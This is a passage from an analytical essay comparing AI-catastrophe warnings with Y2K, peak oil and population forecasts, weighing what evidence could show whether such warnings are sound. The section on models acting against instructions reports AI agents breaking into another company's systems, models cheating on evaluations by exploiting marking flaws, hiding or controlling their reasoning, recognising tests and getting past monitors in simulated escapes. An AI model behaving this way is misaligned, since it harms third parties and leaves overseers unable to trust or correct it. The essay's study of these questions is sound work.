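When governments and companies act on a warning, that is some evidence that the warning is sound, because officials and managers usually consult their own experts before they spend heavily. The US government acted on Y2K, which was a real fault. It did not act on peak oil, and that suited the facts better than a crash programme would have. When OpenAI stops training for eleven days, it evidently believes something could go wrong.

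Government support can be weak evidence that a warning is correct, as the population case shows. Presidents of both parties, large majorities in Congress and the United Nations treated population growth as an urgent problem. The State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA worked on NSSM 200. They had access to better information than Ehrlich did, which made some of their forecasts more accurate, but they still expected much worse hunger than occurred.

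This is partly because officials, like Ehrlich, had good figures for population growth but could only guess at future harvests. Similarly, testers at an AI institute can measure whether a model writes better software than the last one, but they have no comparable test for whether people would permanently lose control of its successors.

Governments also had other reasons to pay for contraception. Many women wanted it, and smaller families could help poor households whether or not a famine was coming. Likewise, a government that tests whether AI models could help with biological weapons may be worried about terrorists and think that talk of extinction is nonsense. An AI institute is therefore decent evidence that officials consider AI dangerous in some way, but weak evidence of whether they expect a catastrophe that ends human control.

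How much adoption should count as evidence for a warning also depends on who made the decision. Suppose, with invented rates, that governments take up 80 percent of sound warnings and 40 percent of unsound ones. Adoption should then raise a reader's belief in a warning from 11 percent to 20 percent. But if the movement's own supporters run the office, they might take up 80 percent of sound warnings and 70 percent of unsound ones, and the same reader's belief should rise only to 12.5 percent. The population programme had Draper and Ravenholt's "true believers", and the American AI institute had Christiano. Their support for the movement does not make them wrong, but a sceptic has little reason to treat their appointments as independent confirmation.

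Adoption of a warning should count for more when the official was unsympathetic to it. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax, so his task force was not simply the work of an ally of the movement. But he announced it a month before the midterm elections, when voters were worried about AI, and that may explain his decision better than any new evidence does.

National leaders have acted on mistaken forecasts of doom. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that fear of another industrial war ending civilisation helped to create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. Reducing the risk of war would have been a sensible aim even if nobody had believed that civilisation was at stake.

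### Did the movement speed up what it feared?

Some people inside the AI safety movement are uneasy about its success. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is "a real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. On this view, the industry absorbed the movement's people and money, kept whatever helped it build better products, and otherwise continued as before.

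Sam Altman made a similar point as praise in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" by interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wants AI development to stop, but the sequence of events supports his claim. People started OpenAI partly because they feared Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic partly because they distrusted OpenAI, so there are now three well-funded competitors where there might have been fewer.

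Safety research has also made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They saw it as a step towards keeping more capable systems under control. OpenAI later used the method to turn a rambling language model into ChatGPT, which attracted 100 million users within months and set off a rush of investment.

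No one can measure how much time this saved. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in the same year, while trying to improve translation, not to prevent a catastrophe. Meta and several Chinese companies have built strong models without much help from the movement. Powerful AI would probably have arrived without Yudkowsky, though perhaps some years later and with fewer people in the laboratories worried about it. Whether those people have made up for the lost years depends on whether their work on control succeeds.

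The argument that the AI safety movement sped up AI development is of little use to critics who think its warnings are false. If advanced AI is harmless, speeding it up did no damage, and the movement's founders deserve credit for the investment they attracted. The argument counts against the movement's strategy only if the danger is real, and it leaves open whether the movement's forecast is correct.

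A better test of co-option is whether anyone can force a laboratory to stop. At present METR cannot, and no American federal agency has clear power to do so. Amodei's proposals would give the government that power over Anthropic and its rivals. If the companies support such a law in principle but weaken it in committee, Kokotajlo's worry will look justified.

Strong government powers can do harm if the forecast behind them is wrong, as happened in India in 1976, when millions of people were sterilized, many by force. Women who got contraceptives from clinics benefited even though the predicted famine never came, but men who were forced to be sterilized were harmed for nothing. Outside testing of AI models is also useful even if the forecast is wrong, because it helps against ordinary faults and criminals. A long halt on training would be worthwhile only if the danger were real and severe.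 The Y2K council closed because the date had passed. AI has no such date, so legislators who grant a power to block training could make it expire after a few years unless they renew it.

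## What evidence could outsiders see before the predicted disaster?

Legislators deciding whether to renew a power to block AI training will need to judge the danger before any disaster has happened. The value of visible evidence depends on which part of a forecast it supports. In 1968 anyone could see that the world's population was growing, and in the summer of 2008 every motorist could see the price of petrol, but the disasters people feared did not follow. People who fear advanced AI often point to similar evidence, that anyone can see how quickly it is improving.

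A predicted disaster happens only if its driver continues and that driver leads to harm, so evidence about the driver alone can raise the chance of disaster only so far. A reader might give AI a 50 percent chance of overtaking people at nearly all intellectual work, and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which makes the overall risk 5 percent. If new models convince the reader that AI will certainly overtake people, the overall risk rises to 10 percent. After that, only evidence about whether such AI would cause a catastrophe can change it.

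### Earlier movements had visible evidence too

The population growth that Ehrlich expected to cause disaster was real, and every new count showed it. The world had about 3.5 billion people when he published *The Population Bomb*. According to *What is driving the global decline of human fertility?*, the population reached 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987. Bongaarts (2009), in *Human population growth and the demographic transition*, put the increase since 1950 at four billion people. The total is now more than 8 billion.

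The link between population growth and harm also looked plausible in 1968. Drought had cut India's harvests in 1965 and 1966, and the country was relying on American wheat. Ehrlich soon extended his forecast to rich countries. In a 1971 speech quoted in *Population decline*, he predicted that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be "a small group of impoverished islands" with some 70 million hungry people. In 2000 the country had about 59 million people, and obesity was rising.

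Some specialists doubted the link between population and disaster from the start. In 1968 the demographer Ansley Coale told the Population Association of America that a US population half or three quarters as large could still ruin the country's water and air if nobody restricted the discharge of waste. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* treats the speech as an implicit criticism of Ehrlich's book. Coale was talking about pollution, but famine also depends on what people do as well as on how many of them there are. Demographers made such criticisms mostly among themselves, and a few took Ehrlich's side, so an ordinary reader would have struggled to find out that the experts disagreed.

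Peak oil theorists had plenty of evidence too. Companies had been discovering less oil since the 1960s, and from the 1980s the world used more oil each year than it found. World crude output hardly grew between 2005 and 2008, although China was buying more every year. The price passed $140 a barrel in the summer of 2008, as one would expect if production was close to its peak.

A high price could also mean that oil companies had invested too little in the 1990s, when oil was cheap. Nobody could tell from the price alone which explanation was right, and by the end of 2008 a recession had brought it below $40. American natural gas output was better evidence. It had begun to climb because drillers were learning to get gas out of shale, and similar methods later worked for oil. The peak oil forecast therefore failed at an earlier stage than Ehrlich's, because its supporters misjudged the driver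 itself by greatly underestimating how much oil could be recovered.

Of the four predicted dangers, the Y2K fault was the easiest to demonstrate. In 1997 a Michigan grocery shop called Produce Palace sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. A sceptic could reproduce faults like this on a test machine. Nobody could seriously dispute that unrepaired code existed or that it would break individual systems.

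People could not test a whole economy for Y2K faults in advance, but they got some evidence in 1999. On 1 April, the governments of Canada, Japan and New York State began financial years that ran into 2000, and most other American states followed on 1 July. Their budgeting programs had to handle dates in 2000 from then on, and little went wrong. This was a fairly good sign that repairs were working and that faults would stay local, although it was weaker evidence about other kinds of systems, such as those that run power stations.

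### How METR measures AI capability

For AI, the driver of the predicted disaster is capability. The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, which estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. The AI often finishes them several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long their successful attempts take. Each AI model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. The curve has this form:

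chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on 10-hour tasks, but reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A model with a long time horizon can therefore still fail fairly often on much shorter tasks.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The length of tasks that models can complete, called the time horizon, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that continued,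 in the summer of 2028 models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year.

Outsiders have checked METR's time horizon figures and found the trend more reliable than the individual numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

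In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, some of the early growth in time horizons made AI progress look faster than it was. The more recent growth does not have this problem, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length above 30 minutes.

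Extrapolating the trend is riskier. METR sees no sign of a slowdown but acknowledges that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth will level off. Hubbert's followers had the same problem with early oil production figures.

### Strong where a computer can check the answer

METR's original tasks had clear instructions and results that a computer could mark, unlike much real work. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models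 on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that there is an enormous gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on their own staff's work, including OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimated that the best models in September could do tasks of up to 26.7 hours with an 80 percent success rate. OpenAI's internal estimate implied that AI could reliably do real tasks of only about 12 minutes, and Google's implied about 9 minutes, so the benchmark figure was 133 and 177 times as long. When he matched the estimates to the models the companies had measured, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times.

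These ratios are uncertain because Naam's starting figure is an extrapolation, not something METR measured, and because Anthropic, which may be ahead of both companies, has released much less data. But even a tenfold gap would matter a great deal to anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027. The time horizon on OpenAI's real work grew between June and October, but much more slowly than the benchmark trend would suggest.

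Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI handles unfamiliar problems, have risen faster still. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Companies can train their models for a famous test once it is public, so the rise probably overstates the general improvement, but eight months earlier even the best models could barely do these problems.

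Unsolved mathematics problems are harder to prepare a model for, because there are no known answers to train it on. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the distances between points in a plane, as The Decoder reported. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems even a slightly better approximate answer is extremely hard to compute. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar.

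These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already written. They also fit the pattern in METR's tests: a computer can check every step of a proof, and AI is far better at work that can be checked this way than at deciding which research is worth doing. Ehrlich's supporters could say that the driver of the disaster they predicted, population growth, was real and large, and supporters of AI safety can say the same of AI capability. The speed at which that capability is growing in ordinary work is still uncertain by a factor of perhaps ten or more.

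The most recent discovery is evidence about harm as well as skill. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. An AI system that could find such weaknesses by itself and chose to use them would have a power that few governments have. In this case, though, people found the danger and began to deal with it. The companies told the US government first, and they say that newer encryption standards are unaffected.

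### When models act against instructions

Evidence linking AI systems to harm has to come from things they do that nobody wanted. The most serious incident is a break-in by OpenAI's agents that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, and METR has since investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A second incident, in September, led to OpenAI's eleven-day pause.

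Lesser misbehaviour is common enough to interfere with measurement. In June METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated apparent cheating. Cheating here means getting a pass mark without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the marking. METR checks for this in all its evaluations, first with software and then with human reviewers.

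Cheating on a programming test is far less serious than endangering lives, but it matters because the developers did not ask for it and had reasons to train it away. A model that learned to pass the test instead of doing the work has a slightly different aim from the one its developers intended. Researchers had predicted this kind of fault before large language models existed.

Developers need to notice such faults to correct them, and this is becoming harder. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which lets people or other programs check it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues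 at OpenAI (November 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, so the problem will probably grow as models get better.

The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated test environments. Recent models succeeded more often than older ones at getting past a monitor that checked only their actions. Because the models were following an instruction, this is evidence about their ability to escape, not their tendency to do so. The July incident is stronger evidence of a tendency, since OpenAI did not want its agents to break into other companies.

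AI companies do not always monitor their models as closely as they could. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. In October they reported several ways an agent could have evaded it. They also said that when their testing began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI fixed this gap after someone pointed it out, much as a Y2K manager would fix unrepaired code after finding it. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

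Engineers can reduce models' misbehaviour, but they cannot yet count on the improvement carrying over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) reports that when older models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores, but separate audits showed no benefit. In December Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote that this sort of training "often generalizes poorly".

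Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of this evidence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. Anthropic made METR remove what Naam calls the most compelling evidence from its November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders can't see a full list of these companies' incidents the way anyone could look up India's wheat harvest in 1970.

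### Skill is not a motive

Critics of the AI warnings have a strong objection to this evidence. A system may be excellent at mathematics without wanting anything, and even a system that wanted to destroy humanity would need a way to do it. If they are right, the skill of AI systems is no more evidence of coming extinction than population growth was of coming famine.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for these missing steps in academic work. They searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for papers on AI and existential risk and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers on other subjects, they analysed the remaining 81. Many papers assumed that AI would become conscious or self-aware, without evidence that it could. One stated that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Others drew conclusions about intelligence in general from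 success at chess, Go or a benchmark.

Bareis and colleagues found that the papers explained the means of destruction even less well. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, money and political support on which any AI system depends. The papers described AI as a lone agent that grows more powerful without needing anyone to own it or pay for its electricity. The review concludes that these fears are closer to "wishful worries" than to a priority for policymakers.

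The criticism is fair to many of those papers but does not address the whole case. Bareis and colleagues searched the databases in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026. They left out books and blogs, where they acknowledge much of the debate takes place. Some of the strongest versions of the argument appear in those books and blogs. The usual argument that people could lose control of AI also does not require the AI to be conscious, just as a chess program blocks its opponent's moves without having feelings about winning.

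Some researchers expect people to lose control gradually, as companies and governments hand over more decisions to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examined two detailed scenarios of this kind and found that they include feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. In both, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička objects that people have always argued over new technologies, organised against them and changed how they were used.

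Ehrlich made the same mistake about farmers. People who see a danger coming usually do something about it, and a forecast that leaves out their response will be too gloomy. People have already begun to respond to AI, as the employees' open letter and OpenAI's new safeguards show. Jedlička shows only that a scenario without such responses is incomplete, not that they will be fast or strong enough.

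Among the podcast guests that Koçak and colleagues studied, about 40 percent of the underlying disagreements over existential risk from AI concerned what would cause what, and 19 percent concerned facts. Optimists about AI commonly argued that it will lack the drives that make animals dangerous, because people design AI whereas evolution produced animals. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligent system would pursue goals that left no room for people.

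### How far the misbehaviour answers the objection

The incidents of 2026 partly answer the objection about motive. The agents that broke into other companies' systems did harm that their developers did not intend. Whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense, a system has a motive for practical purposes if it keeps working towards a result and treats rules as obstacles. Anyone who argued that AI would never behave this way because people design it should now be less confident.

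The same incidents should move many sceptics much less, because they always expected AI to be unreliable, as new software usually is. The reader in the earlier illustration gave the AI warnings an 11 percent chance of being right. Suppose, with invented figures, that misbehaviour like this was 90 percent likely if the warnings are right. If the reader thought it only 10 percent likely if the warnings are wrong, the estimate should rise to 53 percent, but if the reader thought it 60 percent likely, the estimate should rise only to 16 percent.

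Changes in misbehaviour over time would better separate the two views. If misbehaviour is an ordinary fault, engineers should be able to reduce it as models improve, as they made aircraft safer while building larger ones. If the AI safety movement is right, more capable models should find new ways around each fix, at least while companies train them in roughly the present way. The record so far is mixed, with real improvements in some tests and weaker oversight in others.

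Misbehaviour by AI systems is almost no evidence that they have the means to destroy humanity. People break into company computers every day, and the companies involved survived. To cause human extinction, an AI system would have to stay out of human control for a long time and get hold of weapons or other physical power. It would also have to manage without the people who run its power stations and make its chips, or it would soon stop working. In *AI 2027*, AI solves this problem by building a large economy of robots before it turns on people, which is possible but adds several more steps that all have to succeed. People could permanently lose control without all of these steps, since they could stay alive and keep the power stations running but be unable to change anything important.

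The evidence on AI is therefore closest to what programmers knew about Y2K in 1998. They could show that a date fault would break a particular machine, but not that thousands of broken machines would bring down society, and in the end they didn't. AI researchers can show that particular systems break rules and sometimes evade their monitors, but not that such failures will add up to a permanent loss of control. But a date fault stayed the same while programmers worked on it, whereas each new generation of AI models is more capable than the one engineers have just learned to manage.

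It may also become harder to tell who is right. Models often recognise tests, and the visible reasoning that testers rely on is becoming less informative. If companies report fewer incidents in 2028, models could be behaving better or the companies' monitors could be catching less. Ehrlich's critics did not have this problem, because measuring India's wheat harvest did not change its size.

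## When a predicted disaster does not happen, was the warning wrong or was it heeded?

Even if AI companies could show that incidents had become rarer, people would disagree about the reason. Critics would say the danger had never been serious, and the AI safety movement would say its warnings had worked.

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1936 that a public prediction can change how people behave and so prevent what it predicts, whereas an astronomer's prediction does not change a comet's orbit. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become steadily poorer. Socialists spread the prediction, which encouraged workers to form unions, and the unions bargained for better pay.

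When people heed a warning and prevent a disaster, the event that would have proved the warning right never happens. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "Preparedness Paradox" and gives Y2K as an example. But nothing happens after a false warning either, so supporters of any failed forecast can claim that their warning prevented the disaster.

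Some evidence can help show whether a warning was wrong or was heeded. If the remedy came before the warning, the warning didn't cause it. Engineers can sometimes reproduce the predicted failure in a test. Researchers can also look at what happened to people who ignored the warning. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real. If it is real, a town that prepares has a 95 percent chance of escaping harm, and a town that does nothing has a 20 percent chance. Learning that the prepared town is safe should lower the reader's belief in the danger only from 50 to 49 percent, while learning that the unprepared town is safe should lower it from 50 to 17 percent.

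### Italy did little about Y2K and suffered little

Y2K repairs in the United States cost an estimated $100 billion, or $365 per American, according to Nextgov's *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999). The worldwide cost is much less certain. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) put private spending at $200 billion, while the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem cites a journalist's estimate of $500 billion in total.

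In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argues that most of this money was wasted. He points mainly to those who spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing to prepare.

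Quiggin thinks organisations should have repaired the few systems that could not be allowed to stop, and fixed the others only if they broke, which programmers call "fix on failure". He says the evidence for this approach was clear by mid-1999. Gartner expected 35 percent of Y2K failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000, but nobody had reported the failure of a critical system. This is a good argument for stopping the repairs in mid-1999, but a weaker one against having started them, because by then many organisations had repaired their most important systems.

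In *The Millennium Bug*, the computer security researcher Ross Anderson (1999) reached a similar conclusion three weeks before the new year, without the benefit of hindsight. In 1996, fear of the bug had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. He then helped survey the computers and equipment of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University. Some faulty devices needed replacing, but none would have caused a catastrophe if the fault had gone unnoticed until January. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

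Some of Cambridge's most expensive equipment, including its magnetic resonance scanners, was an important exception. It would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers supplied in time. The university could have got by with very little work of its own partly because its suppliers had fixed their products.

### Did other people's repairs protect Italy?

When a supplier corrects a program, every customer who installs the new version benefits, in any country. Multinational companies also fixed the computer systems in their foreign offices and factories and pressed local suppliers to do the same.

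Countries that started late had a much easier job. In 1996, repairs to business software cost one or two dollars per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass four dollars by 1998. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that it instead fell to a few cents, because programmers had built tools that found and corrected most of the faults automatically. Engineers had also learned where they didn't need to look for faults. In late 1998 they expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but tests a year later showed a rate of 0.001 percent. For a country with ten million such chips, this lowered the expected number of failures from at least 200,000 to about 100.

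Quiggin gives two answers to the argument that Y2K work done in America protected Italy. The first is that this could not have happened if the danger really required people to check vast numbers of separate devices. The second is that if it did happen, Australia should have waited too. The first answer is weak, because once engineers had found that a certain model of controller ignored the date, nobody else needed to check that model. The second is fair advice for a small country, but not every country could have waited. An unvaccinated child may stay healthy because the rest of the school is vaccinated, so that child's health doesn't show that the school didn't need the vaccine.

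Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. According to figures quoted by the software engineer Martyn Thomas in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone. That was about $97 per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computers, compared with about $195 in the United States. This comparison makes Italy's effort look closer to America's than it was, because American organisations had been working on the problem for years. Bulgaria is better evidence for Quiggin's argument. It spent only $2 per line and had no disaster, though it also relied less on computers.

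Germany and Japan are poor evidence on whether the Y2K warnings were wrong or heeded. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that Australia's Treasury was puzzled that they were rated as high risks. They may have been better prepared than foreigners thought. Official reports from abroad are not much help, because 32 countries reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported many.

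### Faults that testers found

Y2K programmers could test the warning directly by setting an unrepaired system's clock forward, so they did not have to rely on comparisons between countries. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in Michigan in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the reactor's computers failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and roughly three of those had a fault.

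In the blog post *Mini Y2K on the way*, Quiggin (2005) dismissed such reports as anecdotes that there was no reason to believe. Martyn Thomas, who collected several of them, had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, so he had an interest in showing that the work was worthwhile. But he also admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and Chrysler had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own factory. The stories are credible but less alarming than they first sound. A reactor that shuts down has failed safely, and Kraft found only three bad controllers among the hundreds it checked.

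Fix on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure. The hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for months before anyone noticed. Waiting can cause damage even when a fault is obvious. At the end of 1996, the control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year and shut the plant down, which damaged its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to override the same software by hand.

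The evidence therefore supports a position between Quiggin's and the consultants'. Repairs to large date-handling systems, such as those of banks, hospitals and airlines, prevented failures, some of which would have been costly or dangerous. Small organisations wasted much of the money they spent checking ordinary equipment. No advanced economy left all its computers unrepaired, so nobody can say exactly how bad that would have been. The collapse of civilisation that Gary North predicted was still very unlikely, because the faults that programmers missed did not spread.

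The two sides of the Y2K argument disagree less than they seem to. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin said that hardly anyone had changed their mind. A software engineer replied in the comments that his team had found faults that would have affected a company providing medical tests for millions of people in Queensland. Another programmer remembered filling in a Y2K form for a calculator program that never used the date. Quiggin agreed that the work had mattered in large organisations that depended on correct dates, and said his complaint was about everyone else.

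Quiggin persuasively attributes the wasted Y2K spending to managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for being right and could expect blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if a system failed, while one who repaired everything could always say afterwards that the repairs had worked. AI companies have nearly the opposite incentive because they lose business when they delay a model, so overspending on Y2K is a poor reason to expect them to overspend on AI safety.

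### The Green Revolution began before *The Population Bomb*

Econlib's biography of Merton uses the fear of famine to illustrate his idea. It says warnings of mass starvation helped spur the farming breakthroughs that made starvation unlikely. If that is right, Ehrlich's supporters could say he was wrong only because people listened.

Ehrlich's own warning came too late to have prompted the work that raised wheat harvests in Mexico and India. Henry Wallace, soon to become US vice-president, visited Mexico in 1940 and was struck by how little its farmers harvested. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a research programme, which Norman Borlaug joined the next year. By 1956 Mexico was growing enough wheat for itself. India bought 18,000 tonnes of the new seed in 1966, after a severe drought. In March 1968 the head of USAID called these changes a "green revolution".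 Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* two months later, as India was finishing a record wheat harvest.

Earlier warnings of famine did help to prevent it, but Ehrlich's came too late to contribute. By 1951, advisers to the Rockefeller Foundation feared that growing populations would go hungry and turn to communism, and this fear helped the foundation justify extending its work to Asia.

Birth control cannot explain why the famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen, because world population reached about 4.4 billion in 1980, much as his growth rate implied. Even if his warning led people to have fewer children, as his supporters might say, that would not show it prevented the famines.

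### High prices paid for shale

American shale drilling also began too early for the modern peak oil movement to have caused it. George Mitchell, a Texas gas producer, started drilling into shale near Fort Worth in 1981 because his ordinary gas fields were declining and he had contracts to fill. His engineers had found a cheap way to fracture the rock by 1998, the year Campbell and Laherrère published *The End of Cheap Oil*.

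The US government had helped by paying for shale research after the gas shortages of the 1970s, and Congress gave producers a tax credit in 1980. Hubbert's reputation was then at its height, so his warnings may have made politicians a little more willing to pay.

The shale companies' response to falling oil prices shows that they were driven by price rather than by a fear of permanent scarcity. Oil dropped from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $30 in early 2016. The companies idled about four fifths of the rigs that had been drilling for oil, and American output fell by about a million barrels a day. Companies that expected oil to become permanently scarce would have had a reason to keep drilling. Many peak oil believers had dismissed shale as a financial bubble.

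The price of oil rose before 2008 mainly because demand was growing faster than supply. Fear of the peak may have pushed it up slightly further, and so sent some extra money to drillers. But drillers were responding to the scarcity itself and would probably have done so if nobody had heard of peak oil, so the peak oil movement can't claim that its warning was heeded.

### Repairing dates and aligning AI

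Some people in the AI safety movement see Y2K as an encouraging precedent. *Y2K*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the repair effort as successful practice for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The essay is right that millions of people can cooperate on a dull technical job when they have to, but repairing Y2K bugs and aligning AI have little in common as technical tasks.

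A Y2K team began by listing its systems and searching their code for dates. The search was tedious, but the team knew what to look for. A developer investigating why an AI model misbehaves usually has no faulty line of code to find.

Programmers also agreed on what a repaired system should do. In January 1997 the British standards body published four rules:

- No date may interrupt the system's operation.
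- Calculations must work in the same way before, during and after 2000.
- The century must always be clear, either because the date states it or because a fixed rule supplies it.
- The year 2000 must count as a leap year.

An engineer could check a program against all four. "Help people without deceiving or harming them" is a sensible rule for an AI model, but nobody can test it in every situation, and people disagree about what it requires.

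AI systems are also harder to test. The computers in the Swedish reactor could not recognise that it was really 1998 and change their behaviour. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares AI testing to the drug tests in professional cycling, which Lance Armstrong passed for years while doping. AI models often recognise tests, so the least trustworthy models may get the best results.

Better tools made Y2K repairs cheap, and AI may do the same for alignment research. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, a 2026 essay on the AI Alignment Forum, is fairly optimistic about the progress so far, but its author is "not comfortable" with letting advanced AI align itself unsupervised. People could check a Y2K tool's repairs against the four rules, but they would have no such standard for an AI system's repairs to its successor, and the system itself might have the same fault.

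The same essay compares alignment with the development of steam engines and the Apollo programme, and guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. A Y2K manager, by contrast, could count the programs still waiting for repair. Some Y2K programmers used a shortcut that would work for only another twenty years or so, but they knew the year in which it would stop working. Alignment researchers work on models that companies replace every few months, so a method that works today may need testing again on the next model.

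### What could a quiet decade of AI show?

Once 1 January 2000 had passed, it was very hard to argue that the predicted Y2K disaster was still to come. Ten years without an AI disaster would not settle whether one was still to come. Advanced AI might never have been very dangerous, alignment research might have worked, or governments might have slowed development. It might also be that companies had not yet built the kind of system people feared.

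*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", and that people may draw the wrong lesson from smaller disasters caused by weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to start a plague, for example, companies might say they needed to build better AI for defence. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in 2026 is a little more encouraging, because it shows that a minor incident can change what a company does.

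Researchers can test whether safety work is effective before any disaster occurs. A company could train two copies of a model, leave one safety method out of the second, and give both the same tasks in a sealed environment. This would be the nearest equivalent to the Y2K test of setting the clock forward on an unrepaired computer. If the second copy behaved just as well, the method was probably unnecessary. If it cheated or tried to escape much more often, critics could no longer say the problem was imaginary. The tests would have to be realistic enough that neither copy recognised them as tests.

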